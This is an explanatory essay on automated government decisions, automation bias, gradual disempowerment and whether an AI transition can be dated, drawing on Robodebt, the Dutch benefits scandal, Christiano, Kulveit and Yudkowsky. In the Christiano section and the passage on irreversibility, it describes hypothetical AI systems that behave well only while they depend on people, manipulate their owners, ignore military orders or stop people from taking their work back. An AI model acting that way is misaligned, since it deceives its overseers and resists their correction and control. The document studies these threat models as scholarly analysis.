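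The Royal Commission's 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission also described the system as extremely rigid, because it kept applying the coded rules until a person changed them.

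Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blames Robodebt on people's poor judgement about what the machine could do, and says the machine did not fail. The software did do exactly what its designers intended, but software that works as intended can still steer an institution badly, especially if staff no longer examine individual cases.

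### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software had a smaller formal role. The tax authority used a risk-classification algorithm to identify possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion. Officials could still review individual files, but Niu argues that in practice the classification created a presumption of guilt that was almost impossible to overcome.

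Harsh rules caused much of the harm. From 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). About 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros each after false accusations of fraud. This led to unemployment, bankruptcy and divorce, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021), and the government did resign.

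The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. A second inquiry, into how this could have happened, found in 2024 that the government had acted illegally and that members of parliament and the press had stirred up alarm about fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The algorithm was therefore one of several causes. It directed suspicion towards particular families, but people had written the rules under which that suspicion ruined them.

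Neither scandal required advanced AI. Robodebt relied on averaging and comparing numbers, and the Dutch authority needed only a way to classify claims and a strict policy for handling them. A more capable system might have prevented some of the harm, for instance by asking the Australian worker for payslips. But it could also have made false debts more convincing by writing each person a fluent explanation.

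### Do people catch the mistakes?

Many rules require a person to review automated decisions. This works only if the person notices errors, and experiments on whether people do have had mixed results.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. Niu cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, in which people monitored a simulated flight with or without a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag and followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

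But people don't always defer to machines. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes two experimental findings that seem to conflict. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people can follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Staff in the same office could do both, trusting a system too much until they see an error and too little afterward. Excessive trust is more likely when the system writes fluent drafts, because their errors are harder to see.

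Following the system is often sensible. If its draft decisions are right 95% of the time and a clerk working quickly is right 80% of the time, the clerk will usually add errors by overruling it. Suppose 10 of 200 drafts are wrong, and the clerk overturns 20, including 6 of the wrong ones. The clerk has corrected 6 errors but introduced 14, so the office now makes 18 wrong decisions instead of 10. Review helps only if the clerk can tell which drafts to distrust, which usually requires time to look at the evidence.

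The official also has an incentive to follow the system. An official who wrongly overrules it takes all the blame, while one who follows it can blame the software. The official's signature also lets the organisation claim that a person decided. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

Researchers don't know how often people rely on AI this way outside experiments. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say most studies of generative AI measure whether people use it or are willing to, and few observe what people do with its advice in consequential decisions. They use "delegation" only for cases where someone adopts the AI's answer with little checking or thought. An official who asks a chatbot for background and then reads the file has not delegated the decision.

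### Albania's virtual minister

Government announcements can exaggerate how much authority AI has. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a virtual minister, Diella. *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (MercoPress, 2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public contracts, with no human involvement in the bidding.

There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded any tenders. It began as a chatbot on the government's online portal, and *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that it was still technically a chatbot. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) said that Diella would "eventually" help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. The decree that created the post made Rama himself responsible for it.

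Rama presented a new procurement system in November 2026. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella manages a virtual file for each business. These are informing and drafting roles. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that a second AI system, Gjoni, will work on procurement. Rama said that, contrary to the original announcement, anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually.

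The new roles could still influence who wins contracts, for example if a high risk rating led officials to examine one company's bid much more closely than its rivals'. It therefore matters who controls the data and settings. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. If the accusations are true, replacing the officials who evaluate tenders with software would do little good while corrupt officials ran it.

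### Kosovo and the United States

Neighbouring Kosovo has publicized its procurement software less but given it more authority. The software uses fixed rules, not AI, to check whether a public body has money in its budget for a purchase, and it reserves that money when the body publishes the tender. Albeu's *Kosovo prepares to modernize public procurement as signed contracts fall* reports that public bodies signed 30 to 35% fewer contracts in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The chair of the procurement regulator's board attributes the fall to the new checks, though lower planned spending or delays in approving projects could also have contributed.

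A senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy, according to an essay by Henry Farrell and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The agents would advise, and commanders would still decide. But a strategy document is vague enough to support several interpretations. If officers expected trouble whenever an agent marked a proposal as inconsistent with the strategy, they would start writing proposals that the agent approved, and would end up following the agent's interpretation in practice.

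The same essay says that DOGE, Elon Musk's 2025 project to cut the American federal bureaucracy, applied language models and agents to many open-ended tasks, often very badly. So governments have announced much more than their AI systems reliably do. None of these three countries has a clear public example of advanced AI making major government decisions on its own. Systems that inform officials or write for them attract less attention, and governments seldom publish what those systems leave out.

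### Taking authority back

One objection to the Chancellor Trap is that officials keep their authority and can withdraw a system whenever they choose. Australia withdrew Robodebt, and Rama changed the plans for Diella before it had awarded a contract. A minister can also cancel a software contract more easily than an emperor could replace his whole secretariat.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and emphasises that people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. A clerk may have no real control over individual cases while a minister still controls the policy. Losing control of an office's cases falls far short of gradual disempowerment, which is a cumulative loss of human influence over society.

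A minister needs accurate information to notice that a policy has gone wrong. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and acting that fails if any part fails. Robodebt's human decision-makers had full legal authority throughout, but they took years to stop it.

Withdrawing a system also requires people who can do the work. Suppose the housing office had 20 clerks, who together reconstructed 200 cases a day, and kept only one after it bought the software. The manager could switch the software off at any time, but the office would then complete 10 cases a day and the queue would grow by 190 a day. Hiring and training 19 clerks might take a year, so the manager would have little practical ability to withdraw the system. Some people around DOGE were apparently willing to accept this risk. One of them told a Knight essay co-author that firing large numbers of experts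 would not matter for national security, because AGI would arrive in 2026.

Another objection is that the old decisions were often bad. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can improve low-quality decisions and reach people who can't afford an expert. A tired clerk who handles 200 files a day without software may make more mistakes than one who approves 200 good drafts. The Chancellor Trap doesn't refute this, because it concerns who can correct the decisions, and a system can be both more accurate and harder to correct. For many routine cases, it would be reasonable to give up some control for fewer errors if someone measures the errors and applicants can appeal to a person with time to read the file.

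### AI as a social technology

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and colleagues question whether AI is so different from the institutions it is entering. They describe it as a *social technology*, a systematic way of reorganising relationships between people, comparable to markets and bureaucracies. Each of these makes a complicated society manageable by summarising it. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, a census category summarises a household, and a language model summarises a huge amount of text. Every summary loses information, and what it loses can make some people richer and others poorer.

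One example, from nineteenth-century Chicago, involves no computers. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. Suppose the better grade required an average quality of 60. An elevator owner could buy one load of quality 70 and two of quality 55, mix them, and sell all three at the higher grade. The farmers who sold the two poorer loads would have received the lower price for grain that the owner then sold at the higher one. Farmers believed the system was cheating them but had difficulty explaining how a technical-looking standard could do so.

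The essay also argues that AI could not turn a bureaucracy into a perfect instrument for carrying out its leader's orders, because officials constantly choose between goals that have no common measure. During the Depression, the agency running America's public works had to balance immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the wider economy. An optimiser can find the best plan once someone has decided how much weight to give each goal, but it can't show that those weights are right. If a ministry lets its software supplier set them, it hands over a political decision that may look like a technical setting.

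Power may also move in a direction that the Chancellor Trap doesn't predict. China's central officials have long judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and provincial officials have learned to distort the figures. If the centre switched to reports written by language models, provincial officials could distort the documents that the models read. The switch might give the centre better control over the provinces or give them a new way to mislead it. Farrell and colleagues think the outcome will depend on details of the technology and on how people respond.

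Their comparison is a useful reminder that steering predates AI, but it doesn't show that AI's effects will be as slow or as varied as those of earlier bureaucracies. Many institutions can adopt the same model within months. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) work on *algorithmic monoculture*, which found that widespread reliance on one algorithm can leave society worse off even when it makes each user more accurate.

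Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, independently. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If they all adopt one system that wrongly rejects only 10%, each employer makes half as many of these mistakes, but one good applicant in ten is rejected by all ten. The companies still do the hiring, but a single supplier can now exclude someone from all of them. Farrell and colleagues expect a less centralised economy if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones, so the price of good models may affect who steers institutions as much as the models' abilities do.

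## Gradual disempowerment

The manager of the housing office could switch off the drafting software and hire clerks again only if trained clerks were available. Suppose a country has 100 such offices with 20 clerks each. An office that cuts its staff to one clerk and regrets it can recruit from the other 99. If all 100 offices make the same cut, only 100 working clerks remain, enough to run five offices without the software. Each manager made a reasonable choice that the office could have reversed at the time, but reversing all of them would take years.

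*Gradual disempowerment* is a cumulative loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden seizure of power. Each decision to delegate a task to AI that contributes to this loss may save money or reduce errors, but it also slightly depletes a resource everyone relies on, such as the supply of people who know how to do the work.

### The argument

The best-known version comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument requires neither a jump in AI capability nor an AI that plots against people. It has four premises:

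1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work, consent and participation.
2. AI can increasingly replace people in these roles, which removes the need.
3. Competition rewards companies and states that replace people.
4. Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

Therefore, people could permanently lose their influence over society although nobody ever decided that they should.

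People have some explicit ways to influence institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need their labor. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, even if its leaders don't care about them. A strike works because the factory can't run without the strikers. By replacing workers, AI could remove much of this influence even if the laws on voting and striking stayed the same.

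Culture depends on people in a similar way. Customs and ideas spread when people choose to repeat them, so those that obviously ruin people tend to die out. If AI systems write most of what people read and respond to one another's writing, ideas could spread widely without benefiting people.

States that live on oil revenue partly test the premise that people are protected because they are needed. Their governments depend little on citizens' work, and many give citizens little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also pay pensions to people who will never work again, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. Being needed is therefore only one of several protections, and the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why the others would fail too.

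The premise about competition also applies only in some areas. Companies that sell the same product compete fiercely, but a country's courts don't lose cases to rival courts when their judges work slowly. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would give people more time to respond but would not change the direction of the pressure.

### From profits to taxes to political influence

The following loop connects the economy to the state:

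1. A company replaces half its staff with agents and cuts its prices. Its rivals do the same or lose customers.
2. Across the country, wages fall and profits rise.
3. The government now gets most of its revenue from companies. It loses less than before if it angers workers, and more if a large company leaves.
4. Companies spend part of their higher profits on lobbying and persuasion.
5. The government relaxes a rule that required people to review certain decisions, so companies can replace more staff.

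To illustrate how far one round could shift the balance, suppose the government taxes all income at 30%, and workers and companies each spend 1% of their income on politics.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National income | 100 | 150 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 120 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 45 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 20% |
| Workers' political spending | 0.6 | 0.3 |
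| Companies' political spending | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Companies now outspend workers by four to one, whereas workers used to outspend companies by three to two. The government has 50% more money even though wages have halved, so nobody could tell from its budget that anything is wrong.

Voters could still break this loop, since people's votes count just as much when their wages fall. If the government taxed profits at 50%, it would collect 69, enough to replace the 30 that workers had lost and leave 39, more than it started with. People might also own the companies through their pension funds, and the profits would then be theirs. Defenders of the argument answer that it would be hard to hold a fair share of an economy changing so radically, because the most valuable companies might be new ones that the funds didn't own.

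Several critics have made the more basic objection that this loop moves power from some people to others. Company owners gain influence, which would be bad for everyone else but would not be a loss of human control. Humanity as a whole would lose influence only if the owners also lost control of what they own.

### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) explained how that could happen. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but this trial and error can't help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her. Similarly, a police force can find ways to reduce reported crime more easily than it can tell whether it has prevented crime.

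At first people notice when a measure stops tracking what they want, and they correct it. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to do the correcting, and they judge that AI by another measure. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded, so the investors still own their wealth but can't use it for what they want. He thinks there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

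This is more convincing for some goals than for others. An investor who pays for a hospital can visit it, but one who pays to make a country's politics more honest depends almost entirely on other people's reports.

The other failure Christiano describes begins gradually and ends suddenly. Training favours systems that score well, and a system that sought influence for itself would score well in order to be deployed. It would behave helpfully as long as it depended on people. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might push some automated systems into conditions they had never encountered in training. Their failures would worsen the crisis and cause other systems to fail, until people could no longer recover. In a quieter version, military leaders might give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. If people had promptly fixed every small failure, they might never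 have had a medium-sized one to warn them.

In the comments on the essay, Christiano said that the slow part might look brief to an onlooker, with an open takeover perhaps a year or so later. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In a *decisive* catastrophe, a single superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event whose effects spread everywhere at once. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions, as many AI systems each damage particular parts of society and the damage in one part worsens the damage in another. These disruptions weaken society's ability to recover,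 until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source. Governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

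The story is a good reason to study unemployment, surveillance and misinformation together with existential risk, since each of them could make a later disaster harder to survive. It is weaker evidence that accumulated harms would cause the catastrophe, because blackouts on three continents would devastate a healthy society too. The accumulative hypothesis depends on a shock that a healthy society would survive and a weakened one would not. Kasirzadeh recommends simulations to explore such interactions.

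These accounts share a slow build-up but disagree about the ending:

| Account | What builds up | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe | Damage from many AI systems | A shock causes irreversible collapse |
| Christiano's measurable goals | Reliance on measures that drift away from what people want | People lose influence, perhaps with no agreed turning point |
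| Christiano's influence-seeking systems | Dependence on systems that behave well only while it suits them | Automated systems fail in a rapid cascade |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replacement of people in the roles that gave them influence | People lose influence permanently, possibly in a rich and orderly society |

### How agents, model-building and steering contribute

Agents that use tools can replace people at longer and more varied jobs. Models that help build other models shorten the time before the next group of jobs is affected, and the profits pay for more chips. Software that steers institutions makes it harder for officials to notice what is happening and correct it. Together, these processes could create most of the conditions for gradual disempowerment, but the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

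| Link | Evidence so far | Still conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better agents replace human work | Agents complete longer tasks and write most of Anthropic's code | That total demand for human work will fall |
| Faster model-building leaves less time to adapt | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed | That laws and schools will fall behind because of it |
| Organisations cut human review to save time | People at Anthropic read only a tiny share of their agents' work | That they will also drop the most important reviews |
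| Officials who can't check cases correct errors late | Robodebt ran for years despite repeated objections | That failures in one institution will spread to others |
| Profits from AI become political power | Companies already lobby governments | That the effect will grow with each round |
| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another | Historical analogies | How strong the effect is, and whether anything stops it |

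*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a more direct route from steering to disempowerment. If AI systems quickly allocate resources to whatever seems most urgent, institutions start to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay and rationally eliminate it. AI companies already have an incentive to do this, since their agents spend so much time waiting for people. But the proposal is about institutions after AGI, which nobody can observe yet.

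Another possible link is through individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that deferring to an AI becomes disempowering when, for instance, it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, but is not disempowering in itself. Suppose people who work with AI choose slightly differently than they would alone, and their teams are so efficient that they come to do 90% of the work in a field. If AI makes a team 10 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of project, the field shifts by 9 points, although nobody argued for the change. We don't yet know whether real teams shift like this, and in a harmful direction.

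Experts take some of these dangers seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated competition between developers or states, and the centralisation of power, among the five most severe risks. They gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adopted new safeguards. For the centralisation of power, they put the chance above 10% even with practical safeguards. However, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and the researchers did not ask about a permanent loss of human control. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts worry about the causes of such a loss than that they expect it to happen.

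### Jedlička's critique

If losses of influence reinforce one another, the total loss depends on how strongly they do so. Suppose each point of influence that people lose leads to a further loss of *g* points in the next round. If *g* is 0.5, an initial loss of one point grows to two and stops. If *g* is 0.9, it grows to ten. The loss needs something else to halt it only if *g* is 1 or more. Resistance that prevents 0.3 points of further loss for every point already lost would lower a *g* of 1.1 to 0.8, so a loss that would have kept growing would instead stop at five points.

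In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios count only the first kind of feedback. In his view, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He calls this technological determinism, because technology drives the change and people only receive its effects. He names several processes that could slow, divert or reverse the slide.

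People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, and those who feel threatened can organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. The workers at risk today are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. People whose jobs depend on AI companies could instead form a bloc of "AI-loyalists". Psychological reactions could divide people further, as some may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom.

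Institutions also differ between countries and are hard to change once established. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects several different paths rather than one global decline. Early choices, such as whether developers release their models' weights, could keep countries on separate paths for decades, as the choice of railway track width did.

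He is right that resistance deserves much more attention, and some of it has already worked, as when local opposition stopped data centre projects in the United States. But he overstates how completely the scenarios ignore it, and the main disagreement is about whether it would succeed. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and asks when corrective feedback could no longer contain the damage. *What failure looks like* predicts popular movements for reform and states that try to slow AI down, but argues that the movements would be poorly directed and the states would fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and expect an AI-equipped security force to suppress it.

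Jedlička's historical examples only partly support his side. The machine-breakers lost, and later workers won shorter hours and the vote while factories needed their labour and armies needed their service. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will remove this leverage. If they are right, resistance is most likely to work early, while employers still need most of the people who would take part.

### A rupture caused by expectation

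Jedlička also argues that the expectation of a singularity could cause a sudden break in society before AI reaches any technical threshold, or even if it never reaches one. He calls this a *social singularity* and compares it to a bank run, in which enough customers believe a bank is about to fail that their withdrawals make it fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, if enough people believe that AI is about to change everything, they may strike, seize laboratories, ban further training or invest heavily in a race. A social singularity occurs only when such reactions become powerful enough to redirect the development or use of AI, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't count.

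Anticipation of AI matters to the debate about gradual change because it could make society change abruptly even while AI improves smoothly. Predicting a technological singularity could even provoke people to prevent it. But anticipation doesn't always lead to resistance. A DOGE associate who believed AGI was coming saw no danger in firing government experts, and so was ready to weaken human control for the sake of an AI that did not yet exist.

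The concept is hard to use for forecasting because one can recognise a social singularity only after it has changed AI's course. Jedlička acknowledges that he offers a wider range of possible futures, not a predictive model. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupts them, and that suppressing a revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

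### If AI systems served their users well

AI itself might be another source of resistance. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that giving decisions to AI is not necessarily a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI systems that really shared their goals could give them *more* effective control over events. The essay also suggests that people could deal with such problems as they emerged, whereas a violent takeover might leave no time to respond. If everyone had a loyal and competent AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise to resist the loss.

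In reply to Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman made the related argument that a long period of drift is unstable. If AI systems are fairly well aligned, people will immediately use them to build better ones and to undo manipulation. If people have already lost the power to do that, they will soon lose nearly all control. He could also imagine a world in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's remained under human control.

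Kulveit and colleagues argue that alignment in the usual sense would not be enough. An AI can do what its developer or user wants and still contribute to a result that nobody wants. Suppose the owner of a small company asks a perfectly honest AI adviser whether to replace the staff. The adviser may say that society would be better off if no company did so, but that this company will go bankrupt if it alone refuses. The owner then replaces the staff. Better advice doesn't solve the problem because the solution requires an agreement among all the companies.

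Loyal agents might negotiate such an agreement, probably faster than people could. But in small experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, agents that each served a different person usually did worse than a single coordinator, and the remedies needed somebody with authority over all the agents. An AI adviser might also see that only radical political change would help, but refuse to assist because its developer had forbidden it to undermine the government.

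According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, it is unclear whether the authors disagree with their critics because they doubt that everyone would get a loyal AI representative or because they think such representatives would not be enough. Loyal advisers would make people much less likely to lose influence without noticing, which weakens Christiano's story about the deceived investors. They would help less with unequal power, because even an AI that negotiates brilliantly for a worker has little to offer an employer who no longer needs that worker.

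### What would make the loss irreversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. By this definition, people who can still replace the AI systems and revise the rules are not permanently disempowered, however much work they have delegated.

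The means of recovery could disappear in several ways, the simplest being the loss of skills. Suppose a country stops training surgeons because machines operate better. For the first 20 years it could easily start again, since many experienced surgeons could teach. After about 40 years the last of them would retire, leaving nobody to teach the next generation. The number of surgeons would have fallen gradually, but the ability to train new ones from experience would have ended within a few years.

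Dependence could make recovery too damaging to attempt, even if people knew how to do the work. If automated systems ran farms, transport and power grids for an economy much larger than people could manage, switching them off might cause a famine. A country could reduce its dependence gradually, but it would give up income and military strength while its rivals did not.

Disempowerment is hardest to reverse when the AI systems oppose the reversal. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees", about 12 for every person alive. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop them from taking it back. Unlike the skills and dependence cases, this one requires AI systems that want to keep their position or owners who use them to do so.

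These conditions would probably arrive at different times, and nobody knows how much delegation would cause any of them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to look for the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and to learn to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the concept still needs a formal framework, even for military systems alone. It warns that control may decrease so subtly that people notice only after they have ceded their authority.

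## Whether a gradual transition can be dated

If people can lose control so gradually that they notice only afterwards, it may be impossible to say which day they lost it. The same difficulty applies to AI's abilities and its effects on society. Philosophers have long puzzled over changes of this kind.

### The paradox of the heap

A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But anyone who applies this rule 999,999 times must conclude that a single grain is a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* notes that similar reasoning leads to the opposite absurdity, that no number of grains makes a heap. Most theorists of vagueness think the argument has a flaw but disagree about what it is.

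The AI version starts in a world where people do all the work. Suppose AI takes over one job in a million. That job can't complete the transition, and neither can the next one. After a million such steps AI does everything, yet by this reasoning the transition still hasn't happened. People argue this way informally when they say that nothing has really changed because each new model is only slightly better than the last.

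One way to find the flaw is to let statements be partly true. Suppose "the transition has happened" becomes one millionth truer with each job AI takes over. The claim that a particular job makes no difference is then wrong by only one part in a million, but a million such errors add up to the difference between a world without AI and one in which AI does all the work. So the start and the end can be completely different even though no single step separates them.

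### Three answers

*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists the degree theory of truth, the epistemic theory and supervaluationism among the most popular solutions to the paradox. Each suggests a different answer to the question of when the transition happened.

If truth comes in degrees, the transition may have no date. A historian could say how far it had gone by any given year, and there would be nothing more to discover. Similarly, it gets dark between six and seven in the evening, but not at any particular minute.

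The epistemic theory implies that there is a date, but nobody can know it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that people can't discover, so one grain does make the difference between a heap and a non-heap. Rory Collins rejects this, and it is especially hard to believe for a term as open to judgement as "transformative AI". More plausibly, people sometimes can't know a date at the time because it depends on what happens later. For example, Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to finish doubling within four years. An economist in the second of those years can't tell whether it will, so people could date the start of that doubling only afterwards.

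People can also set a date by convention. Supervaluationists hold that a vague word can be made precise in many reasonable ways, and that a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Choosing one of these ways gives an exact date. The law sets adulthood at eighteen in this way, because people mature gradually but election officials need a rule. A convention for AI would depend on its purpose. An economist might choose a share of wages, while a regulator might choose the first system that could run a laboratory unaided.

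A fast transition would be easier to date than a slow one, even if it had no first step, because the choice of threshold would matter less. Suppose economists agree to measure the share of today's paid work that AI can do, but some put the threshold at 40% and others at 60%. Their dates would be ten years apart if the share rose by 2 percentage points a year, but only one year apart if it rose by 20 points a year.

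### The Industrial Revolution

People compare transformative AI with the Industrial Revolution, which historians have dated differently for well over a century. Arnold Toynbee, whose lectures popularised the term "industrial revolution" in English in the 1880s, dated its start to about 1760. T. S. Ashton put the dates 1760–1830 in the title of a 1948 book, although he warned that "revolution" suggested too sudden a change. W. W. Rostow placed Britain's economic "take-off" between 1783 and 1802. John Nef had found an earlier industrial revolution, based on coal, between 1540 and 1640.

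Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began partly because they measure different things, such as machines, investment or fuel. Estimates of growth have also been revised. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew by about 2% a year in the last two decades of the eighteenth century. Nicholas Crafts later reduced this to about 1.3% a year, or roughly a third of 1% per person. At that rate, average income would have risen by only about 7% in twenty years. Over the same period, the British cotton industry's use of raw cotton grew several-fold, so the change was probably much easier for a cotton spinner to notice than for a farm labourer.

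Adam Smith was an excellent observer of the economy, but when he published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, well after Toynbee's starting date, he gave little sign of knowing that an industrial revolution had begun. His famous example of high productivity was a small workshop where about ten men divided the work of making pins. These disagreements over dating give no reason to doubt that Britain in 1850 was profoundly different from Britain in 1700.

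### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

People who intend to prepare for AGI once it is clearly close need to recognize that point when it arrives, whereas historians can date it later. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that they will never get a clear signal. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. People looked to one another for signs of worry and saw others trying to look calm.

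Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would act as a fire alarm for AI, meaning a signal that lets people react without looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, because most alarms are false, but people can leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected experts to dispute every earlier sign of AGI, partly because they judged how far away it was by how hard their own work felt. Wilbur Wright made a similar mistake in 1901, when he told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

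An alarm in this sense differs from a frightening incident, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, which *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* calls a "warning shot". A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have been a fire alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, but there was no such agreement.

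The public warnings of 2026 support much of Yudkowsky's prediction. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety on the day that OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. Within hours, fears that AI could destroy humanity had overshadowed the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Soon afterwards, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a warning letter that more than 8,000 colleagues have signed. But their concern was different. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the letter warned of harm to mathematics, such as companies closing off lines of research without adding to anyone's understanding.

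In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. This was the closest thing to an agreed warning sign. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign more often than any other in mathematics. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, but the proof didn't produce agreement that AGI was close. Mowshowitz mostly did not change his mind, because earlier results had already persuaded him.

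Yudkowsky seems to have overestimated how much people would need an alarm before they spoke up. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told an Oxford audience that an AI able to develop its own successor might arrive within two years. In the version published in *Import AI 458* (2026), he added that an elegant slowdown would probably be good if it were possible. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wants mathematicians to press AI companies to pace their progress. Respected people can now say such things in public without an agreed signal, but they still don't agree on what to do, and an alarm was supposed to produce that agreement too.

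### When it is fair to move the standard

Sceptics are sometimes right to change their tests for AI after a system passes them, which enthusiasts call moving the goalposts. A system's success can show that a test was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Some people had expected this to require progress towards general intelligence, but Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside chess. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, used more general learning methods, so its victory was better evidence of progress towards AGI.

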